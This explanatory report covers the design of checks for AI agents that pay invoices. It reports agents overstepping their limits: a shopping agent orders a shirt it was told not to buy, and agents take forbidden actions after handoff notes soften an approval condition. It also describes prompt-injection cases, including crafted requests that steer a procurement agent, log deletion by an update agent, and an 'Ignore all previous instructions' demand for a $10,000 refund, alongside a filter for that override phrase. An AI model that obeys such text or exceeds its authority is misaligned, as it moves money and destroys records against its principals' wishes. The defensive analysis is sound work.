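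- The payment mandate goes to the companies that process the payment. It authorises a specific amount from a specific payment method for that checkout.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy, and a closed one covers a finished checkout. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* lists limits such as a budget, permitted payees and a range of dates. If the user is present, they see and approve the final checkout. If not, they approve the open mandates in advance, and the agent later completes the closed ones and signs them with its own key. The open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key. The verifier checks the closed mandate against every limit in the open one.

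The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard for online shopping by agents. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signed authorisation, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature. If the buyer or the merchant later claims a different price, the signed record will show the price they agreed.

The user's protection depends on the limits. An open mandate for "office chairs, up to €5,000, any shop" lets the agent choose the shop. If a dishonest shop misleads the agent, the purchase can still satisfy every limit, and both mandates will be valid.

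PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Google released version 0.2 of the protocol on 28 April 2026. That version added purchases without the user present. Google has also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, where two working groups are continuing to standardise it. The initial version supports payments that the merchant collects, such as card payments. Bank transfers are planned, so a €48,000 transfer against an invoice is not yet its main use.

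### The confused deputy

An attacker can exploit even a narrow, key-bound grant if the agent holding it becomes a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone induces to use its own authority for something they could not do themselves. In the procurement case in the six agencies' guidance, the attacker who compromised a minor tool did not need a financial account, because carefully worded requests made the procurement agent use its own privileges.

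In a simpler case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write to every part of a company's computers. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it and nobody checks whether the employee has permission to delete them.

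The relying party should therefore check both the agent's authority and that of whoever started the request. The two fields in the IETF's draft for agents would supply this information. However, the draft lets autonomous agents omit the field for whoever started the request, and without it the relying party can check only the agent's authority.

Nguyen and Husain tested a rule of this kind in a simulation where one organisation's agent asked another's to mark a student as graduated in the second organisation's records. The rule refused any change to records if the request had started elsewhere. Adding it raised the share of attacks that failed from 16% to 71%. The rest succeeded partly because the rule applied to only one database command, which the agents did not always use.

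The buyer cannot copy this rule unchanged, because every supplier invoice starts outside the company. The buyer needs a step that turns the invoice into its own request, such as matching it with the order or having the accounts department approve it. The authorisation service should issue the €48,000 grant on the basis of that step, and should never issue a grant on the basis of a message from the supplier's agent alone.

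### What runtime attestation adds

An agent with a valid token and the right key may still have changed since the buyer approved it. Someone might have replaced its language model or edited its system prompt (its standing instructions). Runtime attestation is evidence of which code and configuration are running. Nguyen and Husain check the model, the code of one tool, and a fingerprint of the system prompt against approved versions before the agent starts work.

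They measured the effect in a simulation in which agents handled student records. They ran most attacks 75 times, testing five wordings on five language models with three repetitions each. A panel of five models then judged whether each attack had failed.

| Attack | Stopped by identity and certificate checks alone | Stopped with attestation added |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
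| Replacing a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Editing the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 52% | 52% |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the check compares two values that the attack makes different. The 0% is more informative because the substituted model did the job normally and no other check caught the change. Some of the other attacks failed without attestation because the models refused. Those refusal rates may not apply to current agents, since the tests used older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

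When rules for individual actions were also added, 84% of attacks failed, compared with 43% without any defence. Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the values behind these percentages instead of measuring them. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the share that failed rose from 40% to 80%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, and all the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request, so performance is no reason to omit them.

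The evidence for attestation is weaker when the attacker controls the machine. Nguyen and Husain's simulation ran entirely in one process, and the measurements came from the machine under test, so a compromised machine could report the approved model while running another. Special security hardware could make false reports harder, but Nguyen and Husain did not build it.

Attestation can also cover behaviour. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, designed a monitor for agents on supercomputers. It has a list of what an agent's task permits, and checks each file the agent opens, address it contacts and tool it runs against that list. The monitor detected each of four attacks in all three trials, typically after half a second. It raised no false alarms in a separate study of 42 legitimate actions, though that is a small sample.

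Li and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot prevent the first harmful step. In their tests, the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection. A leak that small would be harmless in many kinds of data theft, but a payment order can fit into a few hundred bytes. The payment system therefore has to complete its checks before it releases the €48,000. Monitoring could then help stop the next payment.

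### Testing the grant

Staff can test these checks with a valid token for the €48,000 payment and a few deliberate faults. They should first confirm that the payment system accepts the correct request, then check the reason it gives for each refusal. If the system rejects a stolen token only because the token has expired, it has not passed the test.

- Wrong audience: staff obtain a token that the authorisation service issued for the reporting tool and present it to the payment system with an otherwise correct order. If the system pays, it is ignoring the audience.
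- Excess amount: they order €48,001 with a token for €48,000. They then order €30,000 twice with the same token, which exposes a system that checks each payment but not the total.
- Stolen token: they copy a valid token to another machine without the private key and use it before it expires. If the system pays, it is treating a key-bound token as a bearer token.

In a final test, the grant is correct in every respect but the bank account is false. The grant checks should accept this request, because the authorisation service records what the payment agent may do but not who owns which account. A transaction token does not prevent this, because the service may copy the request's details into the token exactly as it received them, and a false account number would then reach every later system with a valid signature. The payment should stop only when the system compares the account with the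 supplier's file.

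## Checking that the data was not altered on the way

An agent with a valid grant can still deliver an altered invoice. The invoice may pass through the supplier's agent, a mail gateway, the payment agent and a helper before the payment system reads it, and any of these can change a figure, deliberately or by accident. Digital signatures expose such changes, but they help less when the payment agent's language model rewrites the data, so that case needs other precautions.

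### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of an invoice gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to produce two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole document.

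A hash by itself protects only against accidents, because a fraudster who changes the account number can compute a new hash and send it with the invoice. A digital signature closes this gap. The supplier's software computes the hash of the invoice *m* and combines it with the supplier's private key, which nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the result:

signature = Sign(private key, H(m))

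Verify(public key, H(m), signature) = yes or no

If the signature is valid, someone with the supplier's private key signed exactly this data. The data may still contain a wrong account number, which only a comparison with the source would reveal.

A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. It is faster to compute, but the buyer could have produced the code as easily as the supplier, so it would not settle a dispute between them over who wrote the invoice.

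### Verifying the invoice

The payment system has four things to do with a signed invoice before it relies on the contents:

1. Put the data in one fixed form.
2. Verify the signature with a key that it obtained independently of the agent.
3. Confirm that the signer may state this fact.
4. Reject the request if it is a replay, meaning a repeat of an earlier message.

The fixed form matters because a signature covers a particular sequence of characters. These two lines have the same content:

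`{"order":"4711", "amount":48000.00, "currency":"EUR"}`

`{"currency":"EUR","amount":48000,"order":"4711"}`

An accountant would see no difference between the two lines, but their hashes differ, so a signature on one fails on the other. This can happen whenever a program along the way reads an invoice and writes it out again. These false alarms are a risk because staff who see many of them will start to ignore real alarms.

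Both sides can avoid this by agreeing on a canonical form, the only permitted way to write any given content. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, for example, sorts fields by name, removes optional spaces and writes numbers in a standard way. Both lines then become `{"amount":48000,"currency":"EUR","order":"4711"}`. Another solution is to pass the original characters along unchanged and verify them before any program interprets them. This is simpler if all systems on the route can carry the invoice as an attachment they don't modify.

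A more dangerous error is to give different data the same encoding. Suppose the supplier's software joins the order number and the amount without a separator before computing the hash. Order 4711 for €48,000 and order 47114 for €8,000 both become 471148000, so a signature for one is also valid for the other. The fixed form must therefore mark where each field begins and ends.

It should also forbid duplicate fields. An attacker could add a second amount to a signed invoice. If the verifying software keeps only the first amount when it puts the invoice in canonical form, the signature still matches, but the payment software might read the second amount from the original text.

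Even when the encoding is sound, an attacker can alter any field that the signature does not cover. For example, the supplier's software may sign the order number, the amount and the company name. If a programmer later adds the bank account to the invoice but not to the list of signed fields, anyone on the route can replace the account without invalidating the signature. The buyer's system will hold the payment because the account differs from the one on file, but the clerk who reviews it may see "signature valid" beside the false account and conclude that the supplier sent it. The verifying software should therefore pass on only the fields that the signature covers, and list any others as unsigned.

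The second step fails if the payment system takes the key from the invoice or the agent, since a forger can supply their own key. Staff should store the supplier's key when they take on the supplier, or get it through an issuing authority that the buyer already trusts. They should also set in advance which signature methods the system accepts, since some formats let the message specify the method, and even allow "none".

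For the third step, the buyer needs a record of what each key is authorized to sign. Without one, the payment system might accept a change of bank account that the supplier's delivery-scheduling agent signed with its own genuine key. The buyer can add the permitted keys to its source table, next to the party that can settle each item.

### Rejecting replays

An attacker can replay a signed payment order just like a transaction token, because the signature remains valid. The payment system can prevent this by issuing a random one-time number, or nonce, for each payment. The agent includes the number in the order it signs, and the system accepts each number only once. The order should also state its intended payment system, supplier, invoice and expiry time. Without these details, an attacker who intercepts the order before it arrives might use it elsewhere, for example at a sister company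 where the number has not been used.

The supplier cannot include the buyer's one-time number in the invoice because it signs the invoice before the buyer's system issues the number. The payment agent can link the invoice to the number by putting the hash of the signed invoice in its own signed order. If someone swaps the invoice, the hash no longer matches. The payment system should also record the invoice as paid, because otherwise an agent could mistakenly get a new number and pay the same invoice again with a valid order.

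An agent may innocently resend an order if the connection drops after the payment goes through but before the agent receives an answer. The system should then return the earlier result without making a second payment.

Staff can test all four steps by starting with a correctly signed invoice that the system accepts, and then changing one thing at a time:

- They reorder the fields without changing any value. A system that uses a canonical form should still accept the invoice.
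- They change a field outside the signature. The system should report that field as unsigned.
- They sign a false invoice with a new key and attach the key. The system should refuse it because the key is unknown.
- They sign a change of account with the delivery agent's real key. The system should accept the signature as genuine but reject the signer's authority.
- They submit the same payment order twice, and then submit a new order for the same invoice. The system should pay once.

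### Mobile agents and the offers they carried

In the 1990s, researchers worked on a harder version of this problem involving mobile agents, which were programs that moved from one computer to another with their code and data. An agent's owner might send it to several companies' machines, known as hosts, to collect offers for an airline ticket. Because each host ran the program, the host could read and alter everything the agent carried, including competitors' offers.

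In an early guide to mobile agents, NIST concluded that an agent cannot prevent a malicious host from tampering with it, though it may be able to detect the damage. The owner's signature covers the agent's code and data at departure but nothing it collects later. Some systems therefore restricted agents' travel. Jumping Beans sent each agent back to a secure central host between visits, and IBM's Aglets let a host refuse agents from any machine that was not a trusted peer. These restrictions did not suit an agent that chose its next stop based on what it had found.

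In 1997 Bennet Yee proposed partial result authentication codes, which protect each offer with a MAC. The agent starts with a secret key, k₁, that its owner also knows. It uses k₁ to compute a MAC on the first host's offer, derives the next key with a one-way function, k₂ = f(k₁), and deletes k₁ before moving on. It repeats this at every host. Since nobody can work backwards from k₃ to k₂, the third host cannot forge codes for the first two offers. A malicious host therefore cannot alter what the agent collected at earlier hosts, a property called forward integrity. Only the owner can check the codes, because nobody else has kept the keys.

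A host can copy the key while the agent is there, which NIST considered the most serious limitation. If the second host keeps k₂, it can compute k₃ and every later key and pass them to an accomplice further along the route. The accomplice can then replace the third host's offer and give the replacement a valid code, so the owner would not notice the change.

Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998), in *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, designed a family of protocols that link the offers in a chain. Some versions need no public keys and rely on a secret hash chain. In the versions with public keys, each host signs its own offer, so it cannot later deny having made it. In simplified form, the entry from host *i* is

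Oᵢ = Signᵢ(Enc(oᵢ), H(Oᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ₊₁))

where oᵢ is the offer, Enc encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, Oᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry and Sᵢ₊₁ is the name of the next host.

Suppose the buyer had used such an agent to find the goods for its €48,000 order, and the agent visited three sellers.

| Host | Offer | Previous entry in the hash | Next host in the hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €51,000 | The buyer's starting entry | B |
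| B | €48,000 | A's entry | C |
| C | €50,000 | B's entry | The buyer |

If C acts alone, it cannot change B's offer because it does not have B's private key. It also cannot delete B's entry and attach its own to A's without the buyer noticing, because A's signed entry names B as the next host.

If A and C cooperate, the protection fails. A signs a new entry that names C as the next host, and C signs an entry that follows it. Both signatures are genuine and the hashes match, but B's offer has disappeared. The buyer chooses C and pays €2,000 more than it needed to. It has no reason to expect an offer from B, because the agent chose its own route. A host that the agent visits twice can do the same by itself, removing everything the agent collected between visits.

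*Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack* (Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, 2004) traces the attempts to fix this. Cheng and Wei had required each host to get the previous host's counter-signature before sending the agent on. In the example, A would need the buyer to counter-sign its replacement entry, and the buyer would refuse because it had already signed one for this trip. But the scheme failed when an agent went from one host to a neighbour and straight back, because the first host then came both before and after the neighbour.

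Zhou and colleagues responded by linking each entry to the two hosts before it and making each host check that those two are different. They also put each host's temporary signing key inside its encrypted offer so that the owner can detect a substitute. They argue informally that this stops any two colluding hosts, and that an extension could cover more. The drawbacks are that each host must contact the previous one and reveal its identity to the next two.

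In *On the Robustness of Some Cryptographic Protocols for Mobile Agent Protection*, Volker Roth (2001) found flaws in protocols from three research groups, including Karjoth's, and even in some that relied on secure hardware. He remarked that researchers had concentrated on inventing protocols and published little on breaking them. Roth (2002) described the weakness as a vulnerability to interleaving attacks, in which an attacker combines messages from separate runs of a protocol. For example, an attacker might take a signed offer from one agent's trip and insert it into another's if nothing in the signature identifies the trip. He proposed replacement protocols and wanted the agent software to handle the cryptography automatically, so that programmers would have fewer chances to make mistakes.

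Today's agents usually send messages instead of moving their own code, but they still collect signed items from several parties, so the buyer should expect the same two problems. It can counter interleaving by binding every item to one request, as with the payment order. To detect missing items, it needs a check from outside the chain. If the supplier follows its invoice with a credit note for €3,000 and an agent drops the credit note on the way, the signature on the invoice remains valid and the buyer overpays. The buyer can see that a document is missing if the supplier numbers its documents in sequence or its portal shows how many it has issued.

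### Errors by the agent's own model

The cryptographic methods described so far rely on data staying the same unless somebody interferes with it. But a language model can change data without any attacker. When it repeats an account number, it generates the digits again, and they may come out different.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much 19 models damage documents when they edit them repeatedly. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, from accounting to music notation, with real documents and five to ten editing tasks for each.

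Each task is paired with another that undoes it. In one accounting example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original ledger. A program written for the domain compares the result with the original and scores how much of the content survived. It ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but penalises a change to 800 g. Ten such round trips take 20 interactions.

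No model preserved everything on average. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. The average loss was about 25% for these three models and about half for all 19. Results depended heavily on the domain. Most models could edit Python code almost without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%, the level Laban and colleagues count as ready for delegation, in only 11 of the 52 domains.

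Models often completed a round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single later one. These sparse, severe failures account for about 80% of the total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had suffered one after two interactions and 38.1% after 20. A reviewer could catch a steady loss early, since losing 25% over 20 steps at a constant rate would mean losing about 1.4% a step (0.986²⁰ is roughly 0.75). When losses are sudden, a clean result at the start is weak evidence that the data will be intact at the end of a long job.

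Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the best ones mostly corrupted it, which is harder to detect. A payment system can easily flag an invoice with no amount, but a plausible wrong amount will pass any check that the field is filled in.

Results were worse for longer documents. GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but only 59.9% of those ten times as long. Irrelevant files in the working material also worsened results. Giving four models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average. However, Laban and colleagues used a basic set of tools, and a better one might produce different results.

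These figures do not predict how often a payment agent will miscopy an account number. The tasks involve substantial reorganisation, which is much harder than repeating one value, and the score measures damage to a whole document. Models are also improving quickly. Those tested date from April 2026 or earlier, and scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between models released 16 months apart. The experiment is most relevant to a buyer that lets an agent reorganise its supplier file repeatedly, because an account number could change in one of those edits and go unnoticed until the next invoice.

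### Conditions that weaken in a handoff

An agent can also copy all the figures correctly but lose a condition attached to them. Suppose a reviewing agent finds that the supplier's new account needs confirmation and writes "do not pay until the finance department confirms". A second agent summarises the case as "confirmation is still outstanding, but this is a formality". A third agent reads the summary and pays, because the summary mentions the missing confirmation but omits the instruction not to pay without it.

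*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks, such as sharing a document that still lacked approval. In each of 1,296 trials, a reviewing model with the full facts correctly identified what had to happen before the action. A model then wrote a handoff note under one of several conditions, and another model, which could not see the full policy, used the note and limited task information to choose an action. The actual permissions stayed the same throughout.

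| How the note treated the condition | Notes that weakened or lost it | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it over directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept the structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Let a similar past case stand in for approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for someone later to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
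| Compressed it over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Leaving the approval to someone later led to almost twice as many forbidden actions as repeated compression did, even though the compression damaged nearly every note.

Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on the same 64 notes, most of them damaged, running each note through two setups of the acting model. Without a remedy, the model chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The first remedy restored four details to each note: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell to zero. The second remedy left the notes unchanged and told the model to check for visible authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes were still damaged, so the next agent to read one could still choose a forbidden action.

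These rates are not estimates for ordinary office work, because Sun and colleagues designed the conditions to put pressure on the notes. They also told the acting model to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, which makes a softened note more dangerous than it would be with a more cautious agent. The share of damaged notes varied widely among the six model configurations in the main experiment, from 16% to 70% across all conditions, including the harmless ones. But the comparison with direct copying is convincing, because direct copying produced no damaged notes and no forbidden actions with the same tasks and models.

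### Values the model should not retype

Exact values should travel as signed objects, or as pointers to a record, so that the model does not retype them. For example, the model can read an invoice, decide that it is due and choose to pay it. Ordinary software then attaches the original signed invoice to the payment order, and the payment system verifies the signature and reads the amount, €48,000, from the invoice itself. The payment is still correct even if the model mistakenly writes €84,000 in its explanation.

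A model can also miscopy a pointer. If it writes order 4717 instead of 4711, the pointer may lead to another real order. Long random references are safer, since one with a wrong character will almost certainly match nothing. Better still, the software can show the model a short list of open invoices and accept only a choice from that list. The model can still choose the wrong invoice, so the payment system should compare the supplier and the amount with the order before it pays.

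Conditions should travel in the same way. For the new account, the buyer can store a hold with the four details that Sun and colleagues restored:

- Status: do not pay.
- What has to happen first: the supplier's finance department confirms the account by telephone.
- Who can lift the hold: a named supervisor in accounts.
- What to do meanwhile: leave the old account on file and write to the supplier's registered address.

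Agents may summarise the hold for one another, but the payment system reads the stored record and does not pay until the supervisor lifts the hold. A careless summary can then cause confusion or delay without releasing the money.

Staff can test this by placing a hold on an invoice and passing the case through several agents, with instructions to be brief and a tight deadline. They should check both the payment system's response and the notes between the agents, because the system may correctly refuse payment even when a note that another system will use has been damaged. To test whether exact values are preserved, they can give an agent a long editing job on a copy of the supplier file and have ordinary software compare every account number with the original after each step. Checking only the first few steps would miss many of the failures that Laban and colleagues found.

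The rule does not cover tasks that require the model to rewrite the content, such as translating an invoice, summarising a 60-page supply contract or merging two ledgers. The supplier's signature covers only the original, so the buyer should treat the result as a new document written by the agent and keep the signed original with it. Software can do any arithmetic and check that every amount, date and account number in the new version matches the original.

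That comparison cannot show whether the meaning has changed. If the contract requires the supplier to confirm a new account before payment, and the summary says the supplier normally does so, every figure will match even though the requirement has been lost. Before anyone acts on such a clause, a person or the payment system, applying its own rules, should check the signed text.

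## Looking the data up at its source

Signatures cannot detect a value that was already wrong when the supplier signed it, so the payment system must also compare the invoice with the records named in the source table. This comparison takes little computing, but the system can easily send the wrong query to the correct source or infer more from the result than it supports.

### The lookup, step by step

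To check the order number and the €48,000, the payment system does the following:

1. It takes the order system's address from the source table and ignores any address in the invoice or the agent's request.
2. It opens its own connection to the order system and verifies that system's identity before sending anything. The payment agent has no part in this connection.
3. It asks for order 4711 and receives the supplier number, the approved amount, the currency and the status.
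4. Ordinary code, outside any language model, compares each value with the invoice under a rule that staff wrote beforehand.
5. It stores the query, the full answer, the result of each comparison and the time.

The separate connection matters because a record that the agent fetches and passes on is again data carried by the agent. An agent that has read a planted instruction might report a confirmation that never took place, and even one that hasn't might copy a digit incorrectly. The agent can request a lookup and read the result, but the payment system should act only on an answer it received directly from the source. The comparison should also run in code, which applies the same rule every time, regardless of any urgent wording in the covering note.

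*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) provides a good model for the stored record. Churilov checked whether software packages recommended by language models existed, querying each of two public registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov logged every response with its status code, a hash and the time. A package name counted as absent only if both methods found nothing in both rounds, and as unknown if the methods disagreed or a query failed.

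A payment system can hardly wait 12 hours for every invoice, but it should adopt the third outcome, besides yes and no. Programmers often write checks with only those two results, so a timeout has to count as one of them even though it provides no information about the order.

### Matching rules

Each item needs its own definition of "the same".

| Item | Rule | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
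| Order, account and registration numbers | Identical once code has removed spaces and other permitted formatting | 47 11 for 4711 | 4717 for 4711 |
| Amount | Same currency, and no more than the unpaid part of the order plus a few cents for rounding | €48,000.01 | €48,050, or $48,000 |
| Name | Graded: match, close match or no match | Müller for Mueller, after a person has looked | An unrelated company |

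Similarity between two identifiers is not evidence that they refer to the same thing. For example, account numbers that differ by one digit can belong to unrelated people. In Churilov's study, five models all invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which were one edit away from a real package's name.

The tolerance for amounts should be a small, fixed sum rather than a percentage. A one per cent tolerance would allow an extra €480 on this invoice, and a supplier that discovered the limit could overcharge by one per cent on every bill. The invoice should also be compared with the unpaid part of the order. Otherwise, a second invoice for €48,000 would match the order as well as the first did.

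Name matches need grades because companies write their names in several ways. A registration number avoids this problem, so the buyer should compare names only where the source cannot match on a number.

The two values must also be of the same kind. Programmers install some packages under one name and refer to them in code by another. Earlier versions of Churilov's study confused the two kinds of name, and 26 of the names they listed as invented by every model came from correct code. A buyer makes the same mistake if it compares a trade name with a registered name, or a price before tax with a total that includes it.

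### Verification of payee

The European Union now has a lookup of this kind for bank accounts. Under the older rules, a bank had executed a transfer correctly if the money went to the account number in the order, and it did not have to check the payee's name. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks and other payment providers to compare the name with the account number before the payer authorises a transfer in euros. This duty has applied in the euro area since 9 October 2025 and will apply in the other member states from 9 July 2027. The service, known as verification of payee, is free to the payer.

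For the invoice, the buyer's bank sends the supplier's name and the new account number to the bank that holds the account. That bank compares them with its own records and replies, and the buyer's bank shows the result before asking for authorisation. EBA's *A match made in heaven?* (2025), a note from the Euro Banking Association, an industry group, lists four results:

- Match: the name fits the account.
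- Close match: the name almost fits, and the payer sees the name that the bank has on record.
- No match: the payer sees a warning that the money may go to somebody else.
- Verification not possible: the payer sees the same warning.

The payer may go ahead after any of these results, because the regulation forbids banks from using the check to block a payment. A bank that has carried out the check properly is not liable if the payer gave it the wrong account number. If the payer's bank fails to offer the check as required and the money goes to the wrong recipient as a result, the bank must refund the payer. Because the bank will only give a warning, an automated payment system needs its own rule for when to stop a payment.

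### Published results and problems

In *Verification of Payee*, Cazenave and Hollette of the French bank Natixis report figures for December and January, the third and fourth months of the service.

| Result | Share of checks |
|---|---|
| Match | 66% |
| Close match | 13% |
| No match | 19% |
| No answer | 2% |

The figures come mainly from consumers and single payments, because most companies had not yet adopted the check for payments they send in files. LUXHUB's *VOP User Group 7* (2026) reports a better result for its platform for banks, where matches and close matches together have exceeded 90% since December 2025. LUXHUB attributes this to better data from the banks and adjustments to its matching rules.

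Neither source reports how many mismatches were frauds. It is unlikely that anything like 19% of transfers were fraudulent, so most of these results probably come from the way people write names. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* offers a little evidence of benefit. Latvia's central bank had processed 57.4 million requests by the end of February 2026. In a survey, 68% of the population had noticed the check, and half of those said that such services had helped to prevent incorrect transfers. These self-reports do not separate typing errors from fraud.

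The results also depend on the supplier's bank, which chooses its own matching criteria. According to *Safer euro payments* (2026), the Polish bank PKO BP returns a close match if the names differ only in the legal form, such as GmbH. banking.vision's *Verification of Payee (VoP)* describes checks that ignore the legal form. Ignoring it produces fewer false alarms, but two separate companies whose names differ only in legal form would both match.

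The Euro Banking Association lists further causes of mismatches. Companies trade under names that their bank may not have on record. The check allows 140 characters for a name but the transfer allows only 70, so software may cut long names short. Some companies collect money through an account in another company's name. People who keep seeing harmless warnings may start to ignore all warnings.

Payments in files are a particular weakness for a buyer that wants to automate. As banking.vision's *Verification of Payee* explains, a company that receives the results for a file can approve only the whole file. If one of 200 payments is a mismatch, the company has to hold the 199 good ones or risk the bad one. Convera's *Verification of Payee (VoP)* explains that when customers upload files to this payments company, a payment goes ahead automatically after a close match or when verification was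 not possible. Companies may also opt out of the check for files. The buyer should therefore make its first payment to a new account as a single order, not in a file.

Some accounts cannot be checked this way. The European Payments Council maintains the scheme through which banks exchange these requests. In its May update, EPC (2026), it counted 2,768 participating providers, all but 25 of them in the euro area. It is considering extending the scheme to countries outside the European Economic Area that use the euro transfer system, such as Switzerland, but the version that might include them is not due until November 2027.

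### The changed bank account

The payment system should submit the new account with the supplier's legal name from the company register. If it used the name on the invoice, a fraudster could choose both the name and the account being compared. In a comment published with Cazenave and Hollette's article, the anti-fraud coordinator Chrystel-Anne Pomel describes fraudsters who tell payers that the check works better for individuals and suggest naming the company's finance chief as the payee. An account opened in that person's name would then produce a match, but it should not match the legal name from the register.

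| Result | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The account belongs to the supplier, or to another company of the same name | Telephone the supplier |
| Close match | A trade name, a spelling difference or a sister company | Compare the returned name with the register, then telephone |
| No match | A fraudster's account, or a firm that collects payments for the supplier | Hold the payment and ask the supplier who holds the account |
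| Not possible | A bank outside the scheme, or a technical fault | Hold the payment and telephone, with the holder still unconfirmed |

Even a match leads to a telephone call, because it shows that the name belongs to the account but not that the supplier asked for the change. The bank would also report a match for an account that the supplier is about to close, or for one that a dishonest director opened in the company's name.

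Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* similarly advises payers who cannot explain a mismatch to contact the business that sent the invoice, not the bank. They will reach the right party provided they call the number already on file. The buyer's employee should also ask the supplier's finance department to read out the account it wants them to use. The employee types in what they hear, and code compares it with the account in the note. If the employee instead reads the number out and asks for confirmation, a busy person at the supplier may agree without looking.

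The buyer might like to run the bank check on the day the note arrives, before any payment is due, but the regulation does not require banks to offer that. Cazenave and Hollette write that company treasurers want it and that providers are exploring commercial services, while LUXHUB is taking steps to prevent certain checks made outside the regulation's purpose. Without such a service, the buyer must wait until it enters the first payment.

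Identifiers would make the check more precise. The regulation lets a bank match the account with a company's tax number or another unique identifier if the buyer's bank accepts it in payment orders and the supplier's bank has it on record. Cazenave and Hollette favour the VAT number. It would solve most spelling problems and distinguish between companies with the same name, although staff would still have to make the call.

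### Google's refund demonstration

An amount can be wrong even when every system records it exactly as received. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) built a customer service agent that handles returns and writes refunds to a database. A customer who paid $149 tells it to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000, and also asks it to run a script that would expose secrets on the server.

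Saboo and Dong, who work at Google, assume that an attacker can trick the model, and put three protections outside it. Each agent signs its database writes with its own key, any code the agent generates runs in an isolated environment, and a gateway applies fixed rules to prompts and database commands.

An audit of the signatures would reveal if someone later changed $149 to $10,000 in the database. But if an attacker persuades the agent to write $10,000 originally, the agent signs that amount, and the valid signature proves only who wrote the figure. Online shopping has the same gap. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical shopper who asks an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the retailer can show that the order came through the shopper's account.

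Saboo and Dong leave checking the refund amount to the gateway. In their published code, it blocks any update to the orders table that does not contain the text "149.00". That stops a plain $10,000 refund on the example order, but the gateway never reads the order, so it would block a correct $80 refund on another order and allow a $149 refund on an order that cost $80. It would also allow $9,149.00, which contains the permitted text. The filter for suspicious prompts misses the attack that Saboo and Dong quote, because it looks for "ignore previous instructions" and the customer writes "Ignore all previous instructions".

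Shortcuts are normal in demonstration code, and the design has a sensible place for a proper rule. The gateway would look up the order over its own connection, confirm that it belongs to this customer, and require that

refund ≤ amount paid − refunds already made

For the $149 order, the limit is $149 before the first refund and zero after a full one. The request for $10,000 fails however the customer words it, without the gateway having to recognise an attack. But the agent must not be able to change the amount paid. In the demonstration, it writes refunds to the orders table. If its permission also covered the order total, a misled agent could raise the total first, and the excessive refund would then pass the comparison.

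### Identifiers that exist but are wrong

A weaker kind of lookup checks only whether an identifier exists. This catches most typing errors and invented identifiers, but an attacker can sometimes make an invented one real.

Programmers install packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In Churilov's tests of five models from late 2025 and early 2026, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were made up. An attacker who learns of such a name can register it and upload malicious code under it, a practice known as slopsquatting. Registration is free, and neither registry reviews a first upload.

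Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of the packages contained malware. Others may have come from researchers or defenders who wanted to keep the names out of use, but Churilov did not inspect most of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

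About 1% in six months is a low rate, but these are the cases where an existence check gives the wrong answer. The check reports a problem only until the attacker registers the name. Security researchers call this oracle poisoning because the attacker has altered the source the check relies on.

Attackers are not the only cause. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested 300 programming prompts on models small enough to run on a developer's own computer. Half of the invented names that their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality packages with names like those of well-known projects. An existence check passes all of these, so Raj and Sahu added a classifier that estimates a package's quality from its name and registry data. This is useful for an unfamiliar package, but it cannot determine which package the programmer meant. A company can get a firmer answer by comparing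 the name with its own list of approved packages.

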